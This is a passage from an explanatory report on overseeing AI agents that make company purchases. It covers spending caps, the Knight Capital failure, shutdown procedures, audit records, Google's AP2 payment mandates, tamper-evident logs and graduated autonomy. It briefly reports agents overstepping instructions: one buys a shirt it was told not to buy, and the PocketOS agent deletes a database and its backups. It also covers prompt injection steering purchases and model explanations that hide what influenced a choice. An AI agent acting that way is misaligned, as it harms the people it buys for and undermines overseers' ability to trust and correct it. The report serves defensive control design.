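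A cap is much less effective against a slow fault. An extra $5,000 a day would raise average daily spending to $35,500, below both the cap and the alert at $38,000, and would add up to $150,000 in a month. Catching such faults requires triggers on individual payments, totals for each payee and audits.

The cap also has to allow for uneven spending. If the company normally pays $60,000 on the last day of the month, a $45,000 cap will block legitimate payments every month, and someone will probably raise it permanently. FINRA advises brokers to approve and document temporary increases and then restore the original limit. It has found firms that failed to ensure the limit was restored. Software can restore it automatically if every increase has an expiry time.

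Some spending caps fail to stop spending. Morales reports in Tom's Hardware that a Google Cloud customer was billed $18,000 despite a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap, after an attacker found a forgotten public access key and sent 60,000 requests. Some budget tools only send a warning, and others add up spending after a delay, so a fault that runs up charges quickly can far exceed the cap before the tool registers it. Before relying on a cap, the company should set it to $1 on a test account and try to spend $2.

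### Knight Capital and the US rule on trading limits

Stock trading has used fast automatic systems for much longer than purchasing has, and one failure there shows what happens when a firm's limits don't stop trades. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent faulty orders to the market for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) document *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events.

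Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician installing a new version missed one of eight servers. The old version on that server contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders happened to switch it on. The function originally counted the shares bought and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. The server therefore kept sending smaller orders after the customers' orders had been filled, and it produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

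Knight had several controls that might have helped:

| Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Limit on the price of each order | It did not cover these orders, and would not have counted repeats |
| $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up | Nothing connected the limit to the program sending orders |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | It gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and lagged on busy days |
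| 97 automatic emails mentioning the fault before the market opened | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |

Staff then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new version from the seven servers that had it, which switched on the old function there too and increased the losses. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

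A rule meant to prevent such losses was already in force. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also block orders that appear to be errors, based on their price or size, or duplicates. They must work before an order reaches the market and cover the broker's total exposure as well as single orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

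Knight's compliance staff had concluded in 2011 that the firm met the rule. According to the SEC, their assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, so it could not reveal a missing control. A company can find missing controls by listing possible faults, such as an agent that pays the same supplier all night, and asking which control would stop each one.

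The rule does not apply to companies buying office supplies, and Knight's program was ordinary code, not an AI agent. But the controls Knight lacked did not depend on how its program worked. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. The purchasing company can similarly compare the agent's payments with employees' requests, and stop the agent if 20 requests have led to 300 payments.

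### Whom to call and how fast

To avoid Knight's confusion, a company has to decide in advance who gets each alarm, how quickly they must answer, and what the software does in the meantime. IMDA suggests matching the response to the alarm. Minor alarms can wait for a scheduled review, serious ones should halt the agent until someone has looked, and a catastrophic fault may call for shutting it down and switching to a fallback. The purchasing company might use these arrangements:

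| Event | What the software does at once | Who gets the call | Time to answer | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 40% above usual | Holds the payment | The employee who asked for the goods, then accounts | Four working hours each | Refuse the payment after two days |
| Day's spending above $38,000 | Allows payments up to the cap | Finance manager on call | One hour | Stop the agent |
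| More than 100 payments in an hour | Stops the agent | Finance manager on call, then a deputy | 15 minutes each | Keep the agent stopped |
| Credentials in use on an unknown server | Stops the agent and cancels its credentials | Security staff, who contact the bank | 15 minutes | Keep the credentials cancelled |

For the last two events, the software stops the agent first and calls someone afterwards. With a $900 payment going out every minute, waiting 15 minutes for an answer would let another $13,500 through. A needless stop would cost only $610, even if it lasted a whole day and made the company miss a 2% early-payment discount on all its automatic payments. The person on call needs authority to keep the agent stopped without asking anyone else, even if a department complains about late deliveries.

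Refusing by default causes trouble when a payment cannot wait, such as the bill for the company's web servers. The company should keep a short list of these payments and a separate card that an employee can use to make them. An outsider could also trip the breaker on purpose by sending a hundred small invoices at once. That would be a nuisance, but it becomes dangerous if staff get used to restarting the agent without checking first.

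The restart therefore needs its own rules. FINRA describes good practice for "soft" blocks, which hold a suspicious order until someone releases it. Firms write down the steps for handling these orders, staff record why they released each one, and a supervisor separately reviews the reasons. The purchasing company could require the same before a restart and set the daily cap at $10,000 until the agent has run for a day without another alarm.

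An investigation should look beyond the fault that tripped the breaker. In October 2011, ten months before its trading collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The firm fixed that system and added a checklist item. The SEC criticised it for not asking whether other systems could send orders by mistake.

### Making a stop complete

Stopping an agent takes more than closing the program. The agent may have started helper agents with their own credentials, scheduled payments for next week or left a card number with a supplier. Access tokens can also remain valid after the session that created them ends. If a token lasts an hour and the payment system checks only its expiry time, anyone who holds it can keep making payments until it expires.

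Stephen T argues that a shutdown should cover all of the agent's credentials, open sessions and tools, and the credentials of any sub-agents. He also wants the payment system to check at each payment that nobody has revoked the agent's authority. These checks can be quick enough not to delay payments, and they are easier if the purchasing company gives every agent and sub-agent its own identity and keeps them all in one register, as IMDA recommends. If agents share a login, the company can't cut off one without cutting off the others.

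The company should first block payments at the bank, card issuer and wallet provider, since this works even if nobody yet knows which agent is at fault. It can then cancel credentials, stop the helpers and withdraw scheduled payments. Finally, someone should try a $1 payment with each old credential to check whether the agent can still spend.

A company can't always undo an agent's actions on its own. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which agents belong to several organisations or meet on the open internet. The organisation can act alone on the whole system only in the first case. If the purchasing agent has already ordered 500 desks from a supplier's agent, stopping it does not cancel the order. The company can refuse to pay, but it may still owe the money,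 so the shutdown plan should list open orders and name someone to phone the suppliers.

In a 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer, 34% named shutdown procedures as the AI risk for which their institution was least prepared. Stephen T, who cites the survey, proposes that firms set a maximum time between deciding to stop an agent and shutting it down completely, and hold regular drills to measure how long shutdown takes. Suppose the purchasing company aims for ten minutes but a drill takes 40. In a real shutdown that slow, the fault that sends $900 a minute would send an extra $27,000, unless the spending cap stopped it first.

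## The records that oversight depends on

After a shutdown, someone has to find out what the agent did, who allowed it, and why no control stopped it sooner. Auditors and people disputing a payment ask similar questions months later, when those involved may have forgotten the details. A company needs two kinds of record to answer them. The design record lists the company's reasons for choosing its tiers, limits and sample sizes. The transaction record covers a single payment in enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct it.

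Version 1.5 of the Singapore framework, which IMDA published in May 2026, added logging and monitoring to its list of an agent's core components, alongside the model and its tools.

### Why the company chose its limits

The purchasing company reviews payments above $1,000, although the formula gave a limit of $2,500. A new finance manager who found only the number could reasonably take it for a mistake. A design record like this one would explain it:

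| Decision | Reason | Remaining risk | Who accepted it | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above $1,000 | The formula gives $2,500 at a 1% error rate but $1,000 at 2.5%, and the company has not measured the rate | Expected loss of $5,915 a month | Finance director | After three months of audits |
| 300 random checks a month | 95% chance of finding an error if 1% of payments are wrong | A rarer fault could last for months | Head of internal audit | After six months |
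| Cap of $45,000 a day on automatic payments | These payments average $30,500 a day | A fault costing $5,000 a day would stay below the cap | Finance director | When average spending changes by 20% |
| Some card payments under $100 skip approval | Saves 250 reviews, or $2,500, a month | Someone could make many small charges | Finance director | When the agent gains a new way to pay |

If the error rate really is 1%, the lower approval limit costs the company $540 a month more than the best limit would. The finance director may think the extra caution is worth that much, but can only decide to stop paying for it if someone has recorded the cost.

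One named person should accept each risk. IMDA warns that several parties often build and run an agent together, which can leave nobody clearly accountable. It recommends defining responsibilities with outside vendors as well as staff. The company should also date every entry and keep old versions. An explanation written after a loss is much less reliable, because its author knows what went wrong and has a reason to make the original choice look sensible.

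### A complete record of one payment

Suppose the office manager asks for 16 desk chairs, and the agent finds them for $200 each. The record of this $3,200 payment might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Office manager's request of 2 November: 16 desk chairs, up to $3,500, from a listed supplier |
| Agent and model version | Purchasing agent 3.2, with its model version, instructions and list of tools |
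| Rules in force | Rule set 12, in use since 1 October |
| Tier assigned | Middle: 2 for amount, reversibility and text from strangers; 1 for everything else |
| Information relied on | Saved copies of the product page, quote and invoice; last price paid, $150 a chair |
| Triggers fired | Amount above $1,000; price 33% above usual |
| What the reviewer was shown | Saved image of the approval screen |
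| Decision and time | Held on 3 November at 10:02; approved at 10:31 by a named accounts clerk, who wrote "old model discontinued, two other quotes were higher" |
| Outcome | Bank transfer settled on 4 November; 14 chairs arrived on 12 November |
| Reversal | Supplier refunded $400 for the two missing chairs on 20 November |

An outsider can see from this that the reviewer knew about the high price and had a reason to accept it. The record needs saved copies of web pages because a link shows only the supplier's current page, which may have changed since the order. It also needs the agent's version because new tools or prompts can change what an agent does. If chair orders start going wrong on the day someone edited the agent's instructions, the investigator has a likely cause.

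As with the approval screen, software should fill in every field except the clerk's reason.

Surapani and colleagues recommend recording who passed authority to whom separately from where the agent's information came from. Investigating a payment to a fraudster may require both records, because authority might have passed properly from the office manager to the agent to the bank while the account number came from a stranger's email. They argue that people should be able to trace every important action to a person, check it against what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. Few of the deployments documented in the literature they reviewed reliably achieve all three.

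### How missing records defeat audits and disputes

Suppose auditors check 300 payments, find three wrong, and cannot find an invoice for six others. The error rate is 1% if those six payments were correct and 3% if they were all wrong. The break-even approval limit is $2,500 at the lower rate and about $833 at the higher one. Missing invoices for 2% of the payments therefore leave the company unable to tell whether its limit is sensible. Checking more payments would not help if the same share lacked invoices.

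Other gaps in the records lead people to the wrong conclusion. If the company raises its approval limit to $5,000 in December and keeps no copy of the old rules, an auditor in January will see nothing wrong with a $3,200 payment from November that needed approval and never got it. If nobody saved the approval screen, the company may blame a clerk for missing a changed bank account that the screen never displayed, then retrain the clerk and leave the screen as it was.

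Disputes are harder because the evidence is spread across several companies. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by Aashis Luitel, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but none of them links the charge to the instruction. Weeks earlier, the user may have given the agent permission to check out, and the retailer's system shows only that this permission is still valid.

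Luitel thinks a reliable chain of evidence needs a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task, and limits specific to that task. In Luitel's view, it also needs a check before each action, records from the different companies that refer to the same transaction, and a way to detect any later alteration. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. But Fortune points out that the bill does not expressly require a chain of evidence across the different companies' systems.

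### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides part of this chain. Work on the standard continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. In AP2, a "mandate" is a digitally signed permission, which is narrower than the general mandate a company gives its agent.

Two cryptographic tools, digital signatures and hashes, make these mandates useful as evidence. A digital signature lets anyone with the right public key check who signed the data and whether it has changed since. A hash is a short code that software calculates from the data, and changing a single digit produces a different hash.

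Suppose the office manager buys the chairs through AP2 and approves the final basket. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes the following steps:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier signs the checkout, which lists the items and prices.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate contains the signed checkout and its hash. The Payment Mandate contains the payee, the amount, the payment method and the same hash.
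3. A separate screen shows the mandates to the office manager, who confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. Ordinary code has to run this screen, not a language model. The software behind it then signs both mandates.
4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The supplier compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that checkout.
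6. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts that accept or reject the mandates.

If the office manager will not be available to approve the final basket, AP2 uses "open" mandates, which the manager signs in advance. These can limit the sellers, items, quantities, dates, amount and total budget. They also contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. The agent later signs the final, "closed" mandates itself, and the supplier and wallet check them against the manager's limits. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, any limit their software does not recognise counts as failed, and the supplier can ask the manager to confirm the purchase.

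| Record | Who signs it | What it proves in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Supplier | The supplier offered these goods at this price |
| Open mandates | User | The user set these limits for this agent |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | User, or the agent under an open mandate | Someone with authority agreed to buy this exact basket |
| Closed Payment Mandate | User, or the agent under an open mandate | Someone with authority agreed to pay this amount for that basket |
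| Receipts | Supplier and payment processor | Each of them accepted or rejected the mandate it received |

In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the hash of the signed checkout and checks that it matches both mandates. If the supplier has altered the checkout to claim that the chairs cost $230 each, the hash will not match. The mandates cannot prove that only 14 chairs arrived, so the company still needs the delivery note.

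The "user" signature in the table may come from the company that provides the agent, because AP2 allows the provider to sign after showing the user the mandate. The signature then proves only that the provider vouched for the user's consent, which is poor evidence if the user's complaint is against the provider.

AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep these records or how to retrieve them. The supplier may have the Checkout Mandate, while the wallet and the payment processor may have the Payment Mandate. The purchasing company should save its own copies of both, in their exact encoded form, because even an extra space would change the hash. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which can carry AP2 mandates between agents and shops, requires a standard format partly so that formatting differences don't stop someone from verifying a mandate months after the purchase.

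### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature is evidence that someone authorised a payment, but the agent may still have misunderstood what the person wanted, or someone may have misled the agent.

Suppose the office manager signs an open mandate for 16 chairs at a total of up to $3,500, and the agent buys flimsy ones at $215 each because of persuasive text on a product page. The total is $3,440, every signature is valid, and the supplier can point to limits that the manager approved. The manager could have prevented this by listing the acceptable models, but that would have meant doing most of the shopping.

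AP2's designers accept this problem. In their documentation, they assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, treat every agent as a potential attacker, and rely on the signed limits to contain the damage. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on their own installation, since no complete public one was available. They concluded that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent, because AP2 mainly protects data after it is signed, and someone may already have manipulated the information that shaped the purchase. Their tests show that such manipulation is possible, but do not measure how common it will be.

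Software can also misread a limit. AP2's documentation defines the maximum payment in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. Confusing the units would make a limit a hundred times too high or too low, and signing the limit would not correct the mistake.

The company should therefore keep the signed mandates together with the office manager's original request and the pages the agent read. An auditor can then compare them to find where the purchase departed from what the manager wanted.

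### Proof that a person approved

In its response to the Financial Stability Board's draft guidance, the Australian company Design Pty Ltd objected that the draft recommended human approval of large payments without explaining how firms should create, record and later verify an approval. "Human approval" could mean a click, a line in a log or a signed record, and these differ greatly as evidence.

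| Evidence | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A log entry that reads "approved" | Some software recorded an approval | The agent or an administrator may have written it |
| A click from a personal login | Someone used that person's login | An attacker may have stolen the login |
| A signature from a separate device, covering the payee, account and amount | Someone with the device approved this exact payment | The person may not have read the details |

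Design also distinguishes between checking a person's identity and showing that the person meant to approve a particular act. Its response mentions the 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup, in which fraudsters on a call convincingly imitated people the victim trusted. It also says that after Britain made identity checks for company directors mandatory in 2025, fraudsters paid people with real, verified identities to act as directors for them.

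The company wants guidance to favor records signed by a device that only the approver controls and whose authority a firm can limit or revoke. It argues that AP2 and similar schemes from Visa and Mastercard specify the signed record but not the device that signs it, and that they rely too heavily on the user's phone. EU law already requires a certified device for its strongest type of electronic signature.

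Design is developing such a device, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The gap it describes is still real. CNA reports that the final guidance calls for clear approval triggers, but those concern when a person must approve, not how a firm proves that the person did. For the purchasing company, a separate signing device is easily worth using on the 20 payments a month above $10,000, since signing would add 20 minutes of work a month if each payment takes a minute. A personal login with a second security check is probably enough for the chairs.

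Better signatures will not stop people from approving without reading, because a careless reviewer can press a button on a secure device as quickly as one on a screen. To judge whether the clerk checked the chairs, an auditor needs the saved screen, a record of the 29 minutes between hold and approval, and the clerk's written reason.

### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

A transaction record could also include the agent's own explanation for its choice. Auditors should treat this explanation as a lead rather than proof. A language model produces it the same way as any other text, by generating words that fit what came before, so it can be plausible without describing what influenced the decision.

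A model's explanation of its answer can omit what influenced that answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed this by arranging the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. A purchasing agent might similarly choose a supplier because of promotional text on the supplier's website, then write that fast delivery was the reason.

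The company can test such an explanation if it has saved the information the agent used. It could have the agent repeat the choice 20 times with the original pages and 20 times with the delivery times removed. If the agent picks the same supplier 18 times with the delivery times and 17 times without them, fast delivery was probably not the reason. This test requires the same model version, so the company should run it before the vendor retires that version.

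Explanations are still worth saving. If the agent writes that it followed instructions in an email to use a new bank account, the investigator knows which email to look for.

### Logs that reveal tampering

None of this evidence is reliable if someone can change it without being detected. A clerk who approved a false invoice might want to alter the time of approval, and an attacker might want to delete the payment from the log.

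In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the previous one. If someone changes the entry for the chairs, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An administrator with full access could recalculate all the later hashes to hide the change. The company can detect this if it sends the latest hash every night to someone outside its control, such as its external auditor, because the recalculated hashes would not match the auditor's copy.

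This method cannot detect a change made before that night's hash goes out. It also cannot detect an entry that was false from the start or a payment that nobody recorded, so auditors still need to check the records against outside evidence.

The agent should be able to add entries to the log but not edit or delete them. The company also needs a copy on a system that the agent's credentials cannot reach. The PocketOS agent deleted its company's database and the backups stored with it.

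### How long to keep the records

Storage costs rarely justify deleting records. At one megabyte each, 10,000 records a month would add up to only 840 gigabytes after seven years.

Privacy is a better reason to limit these records. The request for the chairs might mention that one is for a colleague with a back injury, and the log also shows how quickly each reviewer works. EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and gives health information extra protection. But tax law requires companies to keep some records for a minimum period, which is generally six years for British companies.

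The company can resolve much of this conflict by keeping different parts of the record for different lengths of time. These periods are only illustrative:

| Part of the record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, invoice, mandate and approval | Seven years, or until the contract ends if later | Tax and contract disputes |
| Saved web pages and approval screens | 18 months | Audits and most payment disputes |
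| Full conversation with the agent | 90 days | Finding the cause of recent errors |
| Reviewers' response times | Six months | Adjusting workloads |

Before deleting a conversation, the company should copy the actual instruction into the mandate, leaving out the colleague's injury. Otherwise it would lose its evidence of what the office manager asked for.

Deletion can conflict with tamper-evident logs, because removing an entry breaks the chain of hashes. A common solution is to store personal details separately and put only their hash in the log, so the company can delete the details without breaking the chain. The company should add a random value to the details before hashing them, because otherwise someone could guess a short entry, such as a name, and confirm the guess by hashing it. AP2 requires similar random values for its mandates.

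AP2 also limits what each party sees. The supplier needs to know which chairs the office manager wants, but not that the manager would have paid up to $3,500. If there is a dispute, an investigator can use the shared hash to link the purchase and payment records.

Once a dispute or investigation begins, the company should suspend scheduled deletion of the records for every payment that might be involved. If a record is deleted during a dispute, the company can no longer use it, and will find its absence harder to explain than if the record had never been made.

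## Loosening or tightening control as evidence builds up

The design record gives each limit a review date. By then, the company will have audit results it lacked when it chose the limit. Graduated autonomy means using such results to decide how much an agent may do alone. At first, the agent only proposes payments and people make them. The company then widens the agent's authority in steps as good results come in, and narrows it if the results get worse or stop applying.

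### From proposing payments to making them

An agent that only proposes payments needs no access to the bank account. This stage adds little cost if the company still employs the people who used to make the purchases. For a random sample of payments, staff should write down their own decision before they see the agent's proposal. Otherwise they could defer to the agent (automation bias), which would make it look more accurate than it is.

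The purchasing company could then move through these hypothetical stages. Payments in the top risk tier, such as those to changed bank details, go to a person at every stage.

| Largest payment without approval | Payments a month above that size | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| None, because staff make every payment | 10,000 | None |
| $100 | 2,000 | Six or fewer errors in 300 random checks of proposals |
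| $1,000 | 300 | Six or fewer errors in 300 random checks of automatic payments |
| $2,500 | 150 | 14 or fewer errors in 900 checks |
| $5,000 | 60 | Six or fewer errors in 1,200 checks |

Raising the limit to $2,500 requires distinguishing an error rate of 1%, which justifies that limit, from one of 2.5%, which justifies only $1,000. These rates differ enough for three months of audits to tell them apart. An agent with a 1% error rate passes about 96% of the time, and one with a 2.5% rate passes about 4% of the time.

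### The case for graduated autonomy, and the attacks it overlooks

The *Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes graduated autonomy in its principle on human oversight. It argues that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them, so developers should use performance data to decide when to relax approval, making autonomy "earned rather than granted by default". It also cites warnings from Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity about approval fatigue.

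The principle does not specify how much evidence is enough. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that regulation has not caught up with the way companies grant and adjust autonomy, and call for research on how oversight changes once people use agents in their work.

A good record in ordinary conditions is also weak evidence of how the agent handles attacks. Suppose fraudsters send the company one convincing false invoice a month and the agent pays them all. Over four months, 1,200 random checks have only about a 12% chance of including any of the four false invoices. If no fraudster has tried yet, even a perfect audit of every payment would reveal nothing about how the agent responds to fraud. A patient fraudster could also send genuine small invoices until the company raises its limit.

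The company therefore needs to test the agent separately against attacks, using planted invoices and hidden instructions but no real money. If none of 300 such attacks succeeds, the success rate for similar attacks is probably below 1%, though a fraudster may invent a different kind of attack. Anthropic warns that its AI reviewer's 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks is not its miss rate on real traffic. Likewise, a low error rate on real traffic does not show how well an agent resists attacks.

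Rare, large payments pose a similar problem. The company makes only 20 payments a month above $10,000. It would take about 15 months without an error to show that fewer than 1% of them are wrong, and the vendor may well replace the model before then. The company should not drop the approval step for large payments because of good results on small ones. Some permissions may never need to widen. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, declined certain high-risk tasks and required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email.

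### A rule for raising the limit

The break-even limit rises as the error rate falls. If audits show that the rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%, the limit doubles from $2,500 to $5,000.

It might seem natural to wait for two clean monthly audits, since 600 random checks without an error put the rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. But an agent that gets exactly 0.5% of payments wrong would pass this test only one time in twenty. Four audits with up to six errors in total work better:

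| True error rate | Chance of no errors in two audits | Chance of six or fewer errors in four audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 22% | 97% |

The company should write this rule down before it sees the results, because an agent that has not improved will still have good months. If the agent's error rate is 1%, a month of 300 checks has about a 20% chance of finding no more than one error. A company that raises the limit after the first such month has a 73% chance of doing so within six months, even if the error rate stays the same. For the same reason, the company should follow a failed test with four new months rather than extend the old four.

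The written rule must also specify which payments the audits cover and name the person who decides. Software can apply the rule as long as the agent cannot change it. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose declaring in advance how far an application's permissions may change while it runs, and enforcing those bounds outside the agents. The purchasing company's software could raise the limit after a successful test, but never above $5,000 without the finance director's signature.

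These audits cover payments that already go out without approval, most of which are small, so they do not directly measure errors in payments between $2,500 and $5,000. Suppose there are 90 of these larger payments a month, averaging $3,400, so that reviewers see 360 in four months. If 1% contained errors and reviewers caught 80% of those errors, they would still have a 45% chance of finding two or fewer, so their results cannot show that the error rate has halved for these payments.

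The company would lose little by waiting to raise the limit. If the error rate is 0.5%, reviewing the 90 payments costs $900 a month and prevents $612 of losses, so raising the limit would save $288 a month. If the rate is still 1%, raising the limit would lose $324 a month. One false invoice for $4,900 would cancel 17 months of savings. The company could raise the limit and audit 30 of the newly exempt payments each month, but the audits would cost $300, more than the saving. A firm with ten times as many payments would have a better case for raising the limit, since it would save ten times as much and collect evidence ten times as fast.

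### How the EU ties exemptions to measured fraud

European payment law has used a rule of this kind for years. It normally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, where payers prove their identity with two independent factors, such as a password and a phone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets payment providers skip this check in certain cases.

An online payment of up to €30 is exempt from authentication only if the payer's earlier online payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. If a provider uses the €100 limit and an agent makes a series of €30 purchases, the fifth needs authentication because the first four total €120. The purchasing company could apply a similar rule to new suppliers. A person would approve the first payment, and small payments would then go through until they reached a set total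 or number, when a person would check again.

Providers can exempt larger payments if their measured fraud is low enough. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets three bands:

| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate for cards | Maximum fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

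The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent or unauthorised online payments divided by the value of all online payments of the same type over 90 days. It covers both authenticated and exempt payments, and it counts fraud even if the provider later recovers the money. The European Banking Authority's answer *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)* explains that providers may not calculate a separate rate for each band. A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.10% can therefore exempt card payments only up to €100, even if it has had no fraud on payments between €100 and €250.

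A provider with a low fraud rate must still assess each payment as it arrives, and authenticate the payer if it finds signs of trouble such as unusual spending or malware. It may authenticate the payer even without such signs, and independent auditors must check its fraud figures.

The bands for cards partly follow the break-even formula. At the maximum fraud rates, the expected fraud on the largest exempt payment is 13 cents in the lowest band and 15 cents in the middle one. In the top band it is only 5 cents, so providers need a much better record there than the formula would require. The European Commission says in the regulation's recitals that the maximum exempt value should correspond to a very low fraud rate. A purchasing company could likewise demand stronger evidence for its last step than for its earlier ones.

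A provider must tell its regulator immediately if its fraud rate exceeds the maximum for a band. It loses the exemption for that band after two consecutive quarters above the maximum and can regain it after one quarter at or below the maximum. Losing an exemption therefore takes longer than regaining it, which is tolerable for a large bank because its quarterly rate covers a huge number of payments. The purchasing company's 300 monthly checks give a much noisier result, so it should wait for several good months before restoring a limit.

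The bands remain in force for now. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), the Council adopted its position on the replacement Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December as the provisional date for Parliament's vote. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably in late 2028 or early 2029. The compromise text published by the Council of the EU (2026) keeps risk-based exemptions and ties them to transaction monitoring. It also makes providers liable for a payer's losses on payments the providers failed to monitor.

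The precedent is limited because authentication checks who is paying, and the fraud rate excludes purchases that were unwise but not fraudulent. A provider could qualify for the €500 band even if its customers' agents bought the wrong headsets every day.

### How users of a coding agent loosen control

Most people who give an agent more freedom do so without a written rule. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this figure exceeds 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, with interruptions rising from about 5% of its turns to about 9%.

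Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy and a gradual build-up of trust. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic adds, in its text published in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may just be changing a default setting to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

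If users based their trust on the agent's performance, they would give it more freedom on tasks where it had done well and less after it made mistakes. The published figures track the number of sessions, not the agent's results, so they can't show whether users do this. The rise in interruptions is also weak evidence of vigilance, because few of the listed reasons for interrupting have much to do with stopping something dangerous. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

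In later data, the loosening looks more like drift than a response to evidence. By June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these users had rules that allowed practically any command. A user who had learned from experience that the agent handled file searches well would have exempted only file searches.

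Experience is probably a worse guide when overseeing agents that make payments than agents that write code. Reid and colleagues call software an exception among the agents' tasks because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. A programmer may see a failed test within a minute, but a company that pays a false invoice may not find out for weeks, and its staff could grow more confident in the agent every day until then. Reid and colleagues also distinguish capability, which is succeeding under given conditions, from reliability, which is succeeding every time. The approval limit depends on reliability, and an impressive purchase is evidence only of capability.

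### What should reset or tighten control

Evidence about an agent applies only while the agent, its work and the people checking it stay much the same. The purchasing company could respond to changes as follows:

| Event | Why it matters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The audits measured a different model | Test it on past payments, then use a $1,000 limit for a month |
| New tool or permission | The agent can make new kinds of mistake | Require approval for every action it adds until tests are complete |
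| New kind of payee, such as foreign freelancers | The audits covered office suppliers | Use the $500 limit for new payees and count errors separately |
| Incident, such as a payment to a fraudster | The controls missed something | Return to the previous limit that day, until someone has fixed the cause |
| Five or more errors in a month's 300 checks | The error rate has probably risen above 0.5% | Cut the limit from $5,000 to $2,500 |
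| Catch rate on planted errors below 60% | Reviewers are missing more errors | Reduce their workload and discount their recent results |

If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the company can never raise the limit under a rule that requires four months of audits. The company can ask the vendor to keep the old version available for longer. It can also run the new version on 1,200 past payments that auditors have already checked, without moving any money, and compare its choices with the correct ones. This test takes days instead of months, but it cannot show how the new version would negotiate with a live seller.

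An agent's behavior can also change without a new version. Bengio and colleagues warn that if an agent keeps information between sessions, it may stop behaving as it did when the company approved it. They cite work by Shanghai AI Lab in which particular experiences stored in an agent's memory weakened its safety. They recommend monitoring that does not rely on the agent's own reports, and saved copies of its memory so that operators can undo a harmful change. The company could give the agent the same 100 test purchases every month. If the results get worse without an update, the memory is a likely cause.

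Vendors can also loosen control. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing manual approval with AI review as the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. This may be safer for most users, but a company should know before its approval step changes. Claude Code administrators can lock the setting for their whole organisation, and a company that uses an agent to make purchases should look for the same option.

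The trigger of five errors would rarely cause a false alarm. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would set it off about once in four and a half years. But it is slow to detect a moderate rise in the error rate. If the rate doubles to 1%, the chance of setting off the trigger in any month is only 18%, and if it rises to 2%, the chance is 71%. The company therefore can't rely on audits alone to decide when to tighten control.

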